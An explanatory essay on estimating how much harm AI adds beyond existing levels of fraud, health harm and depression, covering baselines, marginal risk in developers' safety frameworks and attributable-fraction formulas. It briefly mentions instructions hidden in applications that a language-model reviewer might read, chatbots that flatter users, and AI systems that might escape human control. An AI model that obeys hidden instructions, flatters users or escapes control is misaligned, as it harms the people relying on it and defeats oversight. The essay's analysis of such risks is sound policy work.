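# Measuring how much AI adds to harms that already existed

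## What it means to say AI added to an existing harm

Fraud, false news, unequal pay and depression all existed before artificial intelligence (AI). When one of them gets worse after AI systems come into wide use, AI may have caused some of the worsening, and other changes in the same years may have caused the rest. Saying that AI added to the harm means that the harm is greater than it would have been if the AI were absent or worked differently. Researchers can observe only the harm that occurred. They have to estimate what it would have been otherwise, and this is much of what makes the subject difficult.

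Internet fraud is a good example. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from people who have lost money online. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses at $10.3 billion in 2022, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.877 billion in 2025. In 2025 the center also began to count complaints that mentioned AI, and it recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million.

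Some of the $893 million in losses involving AI might have occurred without it. A romance scammer who writes messages with a chatbot, for example, might have taken the same money with messages typed by hand. This is displacement, in which AI does harm that people or older tools would otherwise have done, and the total stays the same. The count also misses victims who never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article, called the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". That is plausible for losses that involved AI, but the losses AI added could be lower than the figure because of displacement.

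The FBI makes a similar mistake. Reported losses in investment complaints that mentioned AI totaled $632 million, while losses from all investment scams exceeded $8 billion. The bureau concludes from this gap that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved, but the gap is equally consistent with most investment scams using no AI. Losses involving cryptocurrency also rose among complainants aged sixty or older, from $1.65 billion in 2023 to $4.35 billion in 2025. Excluding cryptocurrency losses to isolate the effect of AI would remove nearly three-quarters of the AI-related losses as well.

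Catalogues of AI failures also can't show AI's net effect on harm, because even a perfect list would leave out the harms that AI prevented. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, includes a definition of "AI harm" from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Under this definition, an entity must have experienced a harm directly linked to the behavior of an AI system. The guide for classifying cases adds a weak condition, that the harm "may not have occurred" otherwise.

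Measurements are scarce. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) might do to the information people rely on. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off surveys or laboratory experiments on narrow topics.

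### Excess harm and its two shares

The *baseline* is the situation that researchers compare with the world containing the AI system. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the cause under study had been absent or different. In *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, Höfler (2005) defines a treatment as having a causal effect on a person, relative to another treatment, if that person's outcome would differ between the two. The effect therefore depends on the comparison. A trial comparing a drug with a placebo estimates a different effect from a trial comparing it with an older drug, and neither estimate is mistaken. Likewise, an AI system has one effect compared with no system and another compared with the software or staff it replaced.

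*Excess harm* is the actual harm minus the harm expected under the stated baseline. Take an invented example. A country records 1,000 cases of a certain fraud in one year and 1,300 a few years later, after AI tools have spread. Suppose that without AI the number would have reached 1,200 anyway, because more people bank online. Then:

- excess harm = 1,300 − 1,200 = 100 cases
- share of the total = 100 ÷ 1,300 = 7.7%
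- share of the increase = 100 ÷ 300 = 33%

Someone who compares only the years before and after would attribute all 300 additional cases to AI, which is three times the correct number. That comparison also relies on an unstated counterfactual, in which nothing else would have changed without AI.

Both percentages are correct, so a writer can pick the one that makes AI look more harmless or more dangerous. The share of the total is excess harm divided by all the harm now observed, and it measures how much of the whole problem is due to AI. The share of the increase is excess harm divided by the rise since an earlier date. It measures how much AI contributed to that rise, and it depends heavily on the date chosen. If AI had added every dollar of the FBI's $893 million, that would be 4.3% of all reported losses in 2025, 21% of the rise since 2024, and 8% of the rise since 2022.

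The share of the increase can also exceed 100% or be negative. In the invented fraud example, if cases would have fallen to 900 without AI, the excess is 400 and the share is 133%, because AI both cancelled a decline and produced a rise. If cases would have climbed to 1,400 without AI, the excess is −100, so AI reduced the harm even though cases rose by 300 while AI spread. A negative excess is an ordinary result, but a share of −33% is hard to interpret, so it is better to report the number of cases.

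Excess harm is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many people were harmed and how many were spared. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 20 out of 100 patients die instead of 50, so the excess is −30 deaths. But the second treatment kills about ten people who would have lived without it, while the first kills nobody. Similarly, an AI tool that lowers the total of some harm may still harm people who would have been unharmed without it.

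Counts of the people made worse off, however, can rank options in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this in *Counterfactual Harm* with three tuberculosis treatments, where B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, and C is more harmful than A. Differences between totals cannot produce such a circle, which is a reason to keep the net figure as the main measure and report the number of people harmed beside it.

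### Where the expected number comes from

The example gave the figure of 1,200, but in practice someone has to estimate it, often by comparing people who were exposed to the suspected cause with people who were not. The usual measure is the *relative risk*, which is the risk of harm among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for American judges, gives a case in which 40 of 100 people exposed to an agent fall ill within a year, compared with 20 of 200 unexposed people. The risks are 0.4 and 0.1, so the relative risk is 4. A relative risk of 1 means there is no association, and a value below 1 means the exposed fare better, as people do after immunization.

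A relative risk of 4 does not by itself show that the agent caused any harm, because the comparison may be confounded. *Confounding* is the distortion of a comparison by something that affects both exposure and harm. Green and colleagues give the example of Florida, which has a much higher death rate than Alaska. Floridians are much older, so the difference does not show that sunshine is dangerous. Comparing the mental health of people who confide in chatbots with that of people who do not can run into the same problem. If loneliness makes people more likely both to use chatbots and to become depressed, heavy users will be more depressed even if the chatbots have no effect.

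### Four questions that are easy to confuse

**How much harm does AI add?** This is the question that excess harm answers. In the invented example the answer is 100 cases.

**How much harm would a given measure prevent?** The answer may be smaller or larger than 100. If the country bans voice-cloning tools, some fraudsters will go back to older methods, and the ban may prevent only 30 cases. If its banks hold large transfers for a day, they may stop 400 cases, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Similarly, Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that an estimate of the deaths due to obesity is not enough to work out how many lives a program would save, because a change of diet, liposuction and gene therapy would each affect health differently. She concludes that "preventable share" has no meaning until someone names an intervention that could achieve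 the reduction. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns that ranking causes by their shares leaves out whether removing a cause is technically, socially or economically feasible.

**Did AI harm this person?** The figures don't identify which 100 of the 1,300 victims suffered losses because of AI. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) distinguishes the effects of causes from the causes of effects, using the example of Ann, who has a headache. In a large trial, 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without it. Those rates are enough for Ann to decide whether to take one. But if she takes it and the headache goes, she can't tell from the trial whether the aspirin was the cause. She might have been among those who recover anyway, and no trial can observe the same headache both with and without the pill.

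Causation is only part of deciding who should pay for a harm. A fraudster, a model developer and a bank may each have been able to prevent the same loss, but they may have owed the victim very different duties. *Causality and Association* (2007), a comparison of statistical and legal reasoning, notes that policy considerations are integral even to finding causation in a negligence case. Causal findings also don't divide neatly into shares of compensation. Dawid and colleagues describe Ted, a smoker who lived beside a polluted road and developed lung cancer. Smoking and pollution may both have caused the cancer, so the probabilities that each did can add up to more than 1.

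### Three sources of method

Epidemiology, the study of how disease arises and spreads in populations, has the most developed tools for the first question. Its classic successes concern harms that also existed without the suspected cause. Nonsmokers die of lung cancer too, but Green and colleagues cite a finding from the 1950s that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of it at about ten times the nonsmokers' rate. Epidemiologists use such comparisons to calculate attributable fractions, the shares of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. These tools can be applied to AI, but with some difficulty. People often do not know whether they have met AI-generated content, and Lai and colleagues found that six of the seven scenarios they examined depended on detecting it. The simpler methods also assume, as Höfler explains, that one person's exposure does not change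 another person's outcome. That assumption is false for influenza and presumably for rumors, since a person who has never used a chatbot can hear a chatbot's falsehood from a neighbor.

Toxic tort law deals with claims that a substance made someone ill. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) describes how courts draw on three sciences in these cases: exposure science for the dose, toxicology for the body's response, and epidemiology for the pattern in populations. The law itself adds a distinction between general causation, which is whether an exposure can cause a type of harm, and specific causation, which is whether it caused this person's harm. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) describes a hypothetical suit over the drug benfluorex in which the plaintiff's expert cites epidemiological studies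 as evidence of a causal link, and the defendants' expert answers that the manufacturer's trials gave no evidence of such a side effect. Even perfect statistical evidence that the drug can cause heart disease would be "only very indirectly relevant" to the plaintiff's case. Similarly, a parent who sues a chatbot company over a child's illness has to show that the chatbot caused that child's illness, and evidence that chatbots can cause such illnesses does not establish this.

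Under the aggravation rule in the law of damages, a wrongdoer pays for making an existing condition worse, but not for the condition itself. Suppose a man with moderate depression becomes severely depressed, and a court finds that a chatbot's design was the reason. The company owes him for the difference between the two states. This applies the subtraction behind excess harm to one person, and the before-and-after mistake can occur here too. If he was already getting worse, the right comparison is with the state he would have reached by now anyway. His health on the day he first opened the app is only evidence of what that state would have been.

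### What counts as "AI"

"AI" may mean one model, one firm's product, a feature of that product's design, or the whole technology, and each choice gives a different estimate of the added harm. Lai and colleagues list this lack of clarity among the main obstacles to measurement.

The fraudsters behind the 100 excess cases might have a choice of two equally good models from rival firms. If either model were unavailable, nearly all of them would use the other, and perhaps five cases would disappear. By this measure, each model adds only about five cases, so both firms can truthfully say that their product made almost no difference, even though the two models together add 100 cases.

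*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed system for investigating accidents that involve several AI agents, formalizes the same structure. Investigators replay the recorded events with one agent suppressed and estimate the probability that this averts the harm. When agents can stand in for one another, that probability is near zero for each of them, even if suppressing all of them together would avert the harm. In a chain where every agent is necessary, suppressing any one of them averts the harm. A scam that needs a fake photograph, a cloned voice and a written script is such a chain, so the method would attribute the whole loss to each tool.

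Levine notes that the share of a disease due to an exposure rises as the definition of the exposure widens, provided that the people added have a higher risk than those still excluded. At the extreme, one could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over fifteen. A researcher who counts recommendation algorithms as AI may therefore find a larger share of misinformation due to AI than one who counts only chatbots, even if they agree on all the facts.

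For a design feature, the natural comparison is the same product without the feature. If a chatbot flatters its users, one can ask how they would fare with a version that does not, without settling whether they would be better off with no chatbot. Dawid and colleagues make a similar point about Ann, who took two aspirin tablets. She might otherwise have taken none, taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head, so a claim about the tablets' effect is incomplete until it specifies the alternative.

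The definition of AI can even determine whether an estimate shows an increase or a decrease in harm. Criminals' use of generative AI could add 100 fraud cases in the same year that AI as a whole, including the systems banks use to detect fraud, prevents more cases than it causes. An estimate made under one definition therefore can't replace an estimate made under another. A court hearing a case about one company will usually need the figure for a product or feature, while a legislature considering a rule for the whole industry needs a broader one.

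## Choosing what to compare with

After deciding what counts as AI, a researcher has to choose what to compare it with. For example, a hypothetical chatbot answers health questions for a million people. In one year, 500 of them come to harm because they followed bad advice or put off seeing a doctor. The table compares that number with five baselines, whose figures are also invented.

| Baseline | Expected number harmed | Excess harm |
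|---|---|---|
| Conditions in 2022, before modern AI | 450 | 50 |
| The same people using rival chatbots | 490 | 10 |
| Nurses answering the same questions | 300 | 200 |
| The trend before chatbots, carried forward | 520 | −20 |
| The same chatbot with a rule that sends urgent cases to a doctor | 350 | 150 |

All five results can be correct at once. The chatbot is much worse than nurses and slightly worse than its rivals, but fewer people are harmed than if nobody had released a chatbot.

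The world before modern AI is a fixed baseline, so researchers can compare estimates from different years against it and add up the effects of successive products. This baseline usually includes some AI, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for models that could replace the rare specialists whom a team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Comparing with a fixed date can also lead to the before-and-after mistake. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, notes that threats evolve partly for reasons unrelated to AI. If waits for doctors have lengthened since 2022, more people will be treating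 themselves, and someone who compares with 2022 will attribute the effects of those longer waits to the chatbot.

Carrying the earlier trend forward corrects for this. This method could produce the 1,200 expected cases in the invented fraud example, but the answer is sensitive to the assumed trend. Suppose three years separate the 1,000 cases from the 1,300. If fraud would have grown by 5% a year without AI, it would have reached 1,158 cases, so AI added 142. At 8% a year, it would have reached 1,260, so AI added 40. The trend also has to come from years before the AI system spread, or the projection will include some of the harm the researcher is trying to isolate.

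A company deciding whether to release another model will want to compare it with the models already available, to estimate what the release would change. An organization about to replace staff with software will want to compare the two. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that European transport regulation contains a similar principle, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art.

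A comparison with a safer design isolates the effect of one decision by the manufacturer. The manufacturer can often test it by assigning users at random to two versions, which removes confounding. A product can do badly in this comparison and still reduce harm overall. In the table, 150 more people come to harm with the chatbot than with its safer version, but 20 fewer than with no chatbot.

### The default action

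Richens and colleagues build the choice of baseline into their definition of harm. They start from the counterfactual comparative account, the philosophical view that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. This account does not specify what would have happened instead, so they compare the action with a chosen *default action*. The default might be a placebo when assessing a medicine, or standard clinical practice when assessing a negligent medical decision.

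The calculation begins with what actually happened to the person. Researchers use a causal model to estimate how she would have fared under the default, given that outcome. If she would have fared better, the difference is harm. If she would have fared worse, the harm is zero and the difference is a benefit:

- expected harm = average of max(0, outcome under the default − actual outcome)
- expected benefit = average of max(0, actual outcome − outcome under the default)

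Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the net effect of the action, so the definition splits the net figure into its two parts.

The default can determine whether doing nothing counts as harm. One treatment in the previous section's example saves 30 of every 100 patients and kills none. A doctor who withholds it harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but harms 30 of every 100 patients if the default is to give it. Likewise, a developer who leaves out a safety feature does no harm if the default is to sell the product without it, but may do a great deal if the default is to include the industry's usual safeguards. Statistics can't settle which of those defaults to use, because the choice depends on what users were entitled to expect.

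### When nobody knows the right answer

An organization that replaces people with software often has no record of how many mistakes those people made. The correct answers may be unknowable. A court that detains a defendant before trial, for example, never learns what the defendant would have done if released. The answers may also arrive years late, cost too much to establish, or go unrecorded because an organization would rather not know them. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this situation, defining marginal risk as the risk of the new system minus the risk of the old one on dimensions such as reliability, fairness, security and cost.

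The method therefore relies on observable behavior. Tests of *predictability* check whether a system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. Tests of *capability* use benchmarks, speed and agreement with human reviewers. To test *interaction dominance*, evaluators have the two systems play games against each other, such as trying to change each other's stated beliefs. One system ranks above the other only if it does at least as well on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise, evaluators declare the two incomparable.

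Chen and colleagues tried the first two kinds of test on an organization that assesses written applications. Two human reviewers score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted scores are too far apart. The organization was considering replacing one of the two with a language model. Both the model and the human reviewers gave stable scores, though the model was slightly more sensitive to rewording. It agreed with the human reviewers less than they agreed with each other. The model also saved time, exposed the process to new attacks such as instructions hidden in an application, and may have shifted scores in favor of large vendors.

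None of this shows which process makes more mistakes, because a reviewer can be consistent and still wrong, for example by rejecting every small firm. The model's lower agreement with people counts against it only if the people were right. The method also assumes that the existing process carries a tolerable risk and that the AI brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards, though an organization would want to learn from the assessment whether the AI brings such a risk. Capability scores are ambiguous too, because Chen and colleagues treat a more capable system as both more effective and potentially more harmful.

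An organization can still use the method to find where two processes differ, and so decide where to spend a limited budget for expert checks. But to estimate excess harm, it needs to know the right decision for at least a sample of cases.

### Marginal risk in company policies

Most of the argument about baselines in AI policy is about whether to compare with the world before modern AI or the world with other models in it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), a workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, calls these the *pre-AI baseline* and the *post-AI baseline*. The first contains, for example, only the technology of 2023, and the second includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews AI developers' frontier safety policies, which set out how they will handle severe risks from their most capable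 models, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. It recommends that they state this clearly, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

Developers' baselines varied widely in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic first assessed a model against a fixed 2023 baseline, before taking safeguards into account. Meta asked whether a model enabled any outcome that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, a description that may or may not cover rival models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) concludes that most such policies compare new models with existing AI, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

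Under Meta's definition, a model reaches the critical risk threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies offered equally capable models and a terrorist could use either, neither would meet that condition, however dangerous they were.

Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in London, examined the further step of measuring risk relative to competitors. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them referred to this kind of comparison, openly or by implication. A company that uses it could weaken its safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework allows this only if the company rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk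 of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Companies probably cannot establish all this. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 before it had determined whether its own model had crossed a threshold. Testing a rival's model is harder still, and the rival may keep some of its safeguards confidential. Even with perfect information, the total risk would stay the same only under certain conditions. The harm from bad health advice, for example, depends on how many people use unsafe models, so a second company that weakens its safeguards puts its own users at risk too.

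Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the company used to start from strong safeguards for future models, which it could weaken if competitors lacked them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any safeguards already in place. Under the July 2026 version, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve any decision to proceed in which marginal risk plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

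### How small increases accumulate

Suppose ten AI models come out one after another, and each raises the risk 5% above the level the previous one left. If the pre-AI level is 100, the first release raises the risk to 105, the second to 110.25 and the tenth to 162.9. The risk is then 63% above the pre-AI level, though no release added more than 5%. A rule against any release that adds more than 6% would have allowed all ten. A company planning a model that adds 10% could also satisfy the rule by releasing it in two steps of about 4.9% each.

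The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Each comparison in the example is correct, and the ten increases add up to 63. The mistake is to treat the new level as normal after each release instead of keeping a running total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management in other fields as reducing a risk to an acceptable level. A company that knows only the latest increase can't tell whether the risk is still acceptable.

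When models can replace one another, even a running total understates the harm. In the earlier fraud example, the marginal figures for the two interchangeable models add up to ten cases, a tenth of the true number. Correcting this requires comparing a world with both models to a world with neither.

### The dispute over marginal risk

The case for marginal risk is that it measures what a decision would change. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, withholding a model that repeats them protects nobody. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues, who consider the approach sensible in general, note that catastrophes are so rare and so dependent on circumstances that their absolute probability is hard to quantify. Even so, researchers can often tell whether one model is more dangerous than another.

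Critics object that other dangerous industries do not work this way. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Similarly, a laboratory can't excuse its poor security by pointing to another that is just as careless.

But marginal risk, correctly calculated, doesn't excuse the laboratory either. If two laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of releasing a dangerous virus, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems that might escape human control. A rival's recklessness reduces a company's marginal risk only when both could contribute to the same harm and either contribution would be enough, as when a terrorist needs instructions that either company's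 model could provide.

Critics also argue that if there are only three to ten leading developers, each accounts for roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk, and even a tenth of a serious risk of catastrophe is unacceptable. This estimate holds when the risks are small and independent. When they are large, the marginal figure can be much lower. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance is 75% with two developers and 87.5% with all three, so the third adds only 12.5 percentage points, or a seventh of the total. This strengthens the critics' case, since the third developer's contribution looks small mainly because the other two already make catastrophe likely.

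Another objection is that marginal risk takes competitors' behavior as given. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to avoid those risks, but its competitors could, and each of them can make the same argument about Anthropic's systems. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible company could end up setting the standard for the industry. Anthropic answers that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections.

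The right comparison depends on who is making the decision. A developer that can't control its rivals needs to know what its own release would change. A government that can regulate every developer at once should compare the world with all their models to the world without them. If a company reports only its own marginal risk, the government still lacks the comparison it needs.

### Displacement

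Displacement can account for much of the harm that involves AI. Suppose that criminals used AI in 250 of the 1,300 hypothetical fraud cases, and that AI prevented no fraud elsewhere. AI added 100 cases, so the other 150 would have happened anyway. Displacement therefore makes up 60% of the fraud involving AI, and counting every such case would overstate AI's contribution by a factor of 2.5.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same when a company weakens its safeguards to match a rival's. Criminals must already know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The same conditions can help show whether AI has merely displaced older tools. A fraudster who writes fluent English could easily manage without a chatbot, while one who doesn't know the language may have no good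 substitute. Someone who combines a chatbot with a stolen list of customers may achieve more than they could with either alone.

AI can also add harm by speeding up what people could already do. Suppose a fraudster had time to write to ten people a day by hand, and now writes to a thousand with a chatbot. At most ten of those messages replace ones he would have sent anyway. A researcher who only checked whether the fraudster could have written a single message himself would miss the at least 990 additional messages. Similarly, a false article written by AI may replace one that a person would have written, or it may add to the total.

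What counts as displacement depends on the baseline. If a criminal commits fraud with one company's chatbot and could easily have used a rival's, the fraud is displacement compared with a world where only the rival's chatbot was available, but it may still be an addition compared with 2022.

### What to state about the baseline

A report on added harm should name its baseline, give its date, and specify which AI tools it includes. "Compared with existing technology" is too vague, because existing technology may include a model released last month. The report should also explain what its authors assume people would have done without the system, and how they estimated the harm in that case. If they projected a trend, they should show how the result changes with other plausible trends.

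Chen and colleagues recommend that developers publish a short summary with every release, giving the baselines and the main differences in risk. When developers release models in quick succession, the summary also needs to include the total increase in risk since a fixed date, or readers will see only the increase from the latest release.

The company behind the invented health chatbot could report that its product harmed 10 more people in a year than rival chatbots would have, 150 more than a version that refers urgent cases to a doctor, and 20 fewer than if the earlier trend had continued without chatbots. If it published only the first figure, readers wouldn't learn that referring urgent cases to a doctor could have prevented harm to 150 people.

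## Calculating the share of harm due to an exposure

Epidemiologists express the harm that an exposure adds as the *population attributable fraction*, the fraction of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure. This is the share of the total, with a baseline in which nobody is exposed. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, write it as:

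- population attributable fraction = (P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)) ÷ P(Y = 1)

P(Y = 1) is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population suffers the harm, and P(Y₀ = 1) is what that probability would be if nobody were exposed. Two formulas for estimating the fraction are in common use. Morton Levin introduced one in 1953 in a paper on lung cancer, and Olli Miettinen published the other in 1974:

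- Levin's formula: p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))
- Miettinen's formula: p_c × (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Here p is the proportion of the population exposed, p_c is the proportion of cases who were exposed, and RR is the relative risk. The last part of Miettinen's formula, (RR − 1) ÷ RR, is the *attributable fraction among the exposed*, which is calculated only for cases who were exposed.

### A worked example

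In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 30,000 use a companion chatbot. Over a year, 4,500 users (15%) and 7,000 of the 70,000 non-users (10%) become depressed. The relative risk is therefore 1.5, and users make up 39.1% of the 11,500 cases.

If the users would otherwise have had the non-users' risk of 10%, then 3,000 of them would have become depressed anyway, and the chatbot added 1,500 cases. That is 13% of all cases and 33% of the cases among users. Both formulas give the same population fraction:

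- Levin: 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 13.0%
- Miettinen: 0.391 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 13.0%

The 33% describes users as a group, and it takes further assumptions to turn it into the probability that the chatbot caused a particular user's depression.

But the users may already have been at higher risk. Suppose 30% of them were lonely before they started using the app, compared with 20% of non-users, and that lonely people are six times as likely to become depressed. A researcher who knows this can assume that, without the app, lonely users would have had the same risk as lonely non-users (30%), and other users the same risk as other non-users (5%).

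| Group | People | Cases | Cases expected without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely users | 9,000 | 3,240 | 2,700 |
| Other users | 21,000 | 1,260 | 1,050 |
| Lonely non-users | 14,000 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Other non-users | 56,000 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 11,500 | 10,750 |

The chatbot added 750 cases, half as many as the crude comparison suggested. In both groups of users the relative risk is 1.2, and the two formulas now disagree:

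- Levin: 0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 5.7%
- Miettinen: 0.391 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2 = 6.5%

Miettinen's formula correctly gives 6.5%, because the chatbot added 750 of the town's 11,500 cases. Levin's formula assumes that users and non-users would have the same risk without the chatbot. If that risk were 10%, raising it by a fifth among users would add 600 cases, which is 5.7% of the resulting total of 10,600. But users are more likely to be lonely, so their risk without the chatbot would have been 12.5%, and the same proportional increase adds 750 cases. Miettinen's formula starts from the cases that users actually had, which already reflect their loneliness.

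### How much the choice of formula matters

Ferguson and colleagues derive the size of the error when the relative risk is the same in every group:

- Levin's result ÷ correct result = C × (1 + p(RRᵤ − 1)) ÷ (1 + p(C × RRᵤ − 1))

RRᵤ is the unadjusted relative risk, and C is the adjusted relative risk divided by the unadjusted one. In the town, C is 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8, and Levin's result is 87% of the correct one. The proportional error grows as confounding gets stronger and as exposure gets rarer. If 1% of the town used the chatbot, Levin's result would be 80% of the correct one. When the exposed people started out at lower risk than everyone else, Levin's formula overestimates the share of harm instead.

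Ferguson and colleagues consider this error generally quite small, and probably minor compared with the other errors in such estimates. Erren and Morfeld are more worried in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* (2011), citing simulations in which the error was around 20%. In the town, using the wrong formula makes the answer 0.8 percentage points too low, while ignoring loneliness makes it 6.5 points too high, so a researcher with limited time would do better to spend it on the confounding.

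Levin's formula remains popular because published studies are more likely to report the share of people who were exposed than the share of cases who were exposed. Ferguson and colleagues point out that researchers can calculate the share of cases exposed as p × RRᵤ ÷ (1 + p(RRᵤ − 1)), which gives the correct 39.1% in the town. The calculation requires an unadjusted relative risk that holds in the population under study. One from another country may not hold, since chatbot users there may be no lonelier than anyone else.

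The formulas have confused even specialists. Khosravi and Mansournia (2019), in *Issues with incorrect computing of population attributable fraction (PAF)*, criticized a study of coal-fired power plants and lung cancer partly because it used Levin's formula, which is unreliable when there is confounding. Lin and Chen (2019), in *Estimation and application of population attributable fraction in ecological studies*, replied with a proof that the two formulas always agree. Their algebra is correct, but it defines relative risk as the raw ratio of the risk in exposed people to the risk in unexposed people. The proof therefore doesn't cover adjusted relative risks, which are the ones in dispute.

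Miettinen's formula can give the wrong answer when the exposure affects some groups more strongly than others. Ferguson and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which high blood pressure multiplies the risk of a disease by 1.5 among active people and by 3 among inactive people. The correct fraction is 38.5%, but the formula gives 34.6% when used with the average relative risk for the whole population. It gives the correct fraction only when used with the average for people who have high blood pressure.

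The total can also hide differences between groups. Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, show that the total is an average of the groups' fractions, weighted by each group's share of the cases. In the town, the fraction is 7.3% among lonely people and 5.2% among others. Lonely people are only 23% of the population but account for 65% of the cases, so the total is closer to their fraction. Gonçalves and Suzuki recommend reporting the groups separately, which would also show whether a chatbot harms some people while helping others.

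### Light and heavy use

Dividing people into users and non-users treats five minutes a week like five hours a day. Both formulas have versions for several levels of exposure. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, give a general form of Levin's, and Ferguson and colleagues give one of Miettinen's:

- Levin's, extended: (Σ pᵢRRᵢ − Σ p′ᵢRRᵢ) ÷ Σ pᵢRRᵢ
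- Miettinen's, extended: Σ p_cᵢ × (RRᵢ − 1) ÷ RRᵢ

Σ means the sum over all levels of exposure. pᵢ is the proportion of the population at level i, p′ᵢ is the proportion who would be at that level in the alternative situation, and p_cᵢ is the proportion of cases at that level. RRᵢ is the risk at level i relative to a reference level, such as no use. For a continuous measure such as hours per day, the sums become integrals. Statistical software often reports the logarithm of the relative risk, β, and *Attributable risk from distributed lag models* gives the attributable fraction among people at one level of exposure as 1 − e^(−β).

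Suppose the town's chatbot users include 20,000 light users, with 2,500 cases and an adjusted relative risk of 1, and 10,000 heavy users, with 2,000 cases and a relative risk of 1.6. Heavy users make up 17.4% of all cases, so Miettinen's formula gives 0.174 × 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 6.5%. The total is the same as before, but all 750 additional cases are now among heavy users. A limit on daily use could then prevent as much depression as removing the chatbot, if heavy users who cut back would have the same risk as light users.

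The comparison can be with the level of exposure that carries the least risk instead of with zero exposure. Nobody can have a blood pressure of zero, so Plass and colleagues describe comparing it with a systolic pressure of about 120, the level with the least risk. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI may likewise be beneficial in moderation and harmful at the extremes. If so, comparing everyone with light users would show more added harm than comparing them with non-users.

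Broad categories are especially risky when a relative risk comes from one population and the exposure figures from another. Erren and Morfeld cite an example with Swedish and American data in which the fraction was 25% with two categories of exposure and 15% with three. The same kind of error would occur if someone applied the first town's relative risk of 1.2 to a second town where 30% of adults also use the chatbot, but all of them lightly. The formulas would give hundreds of additional cases when the true number was zero.

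### Whether the exposure causes the harm

All these formulas assume that the exposure causes the increase in risk, which is unproven for AI and depression. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Among those who used AI at least daily, 32.0% had symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjusting for age, gender, income and other characteristics, the odds ratio was 1.29. The odds are the probability of having a condition divided by the probability of not having it. When depression is this common, an odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.2.

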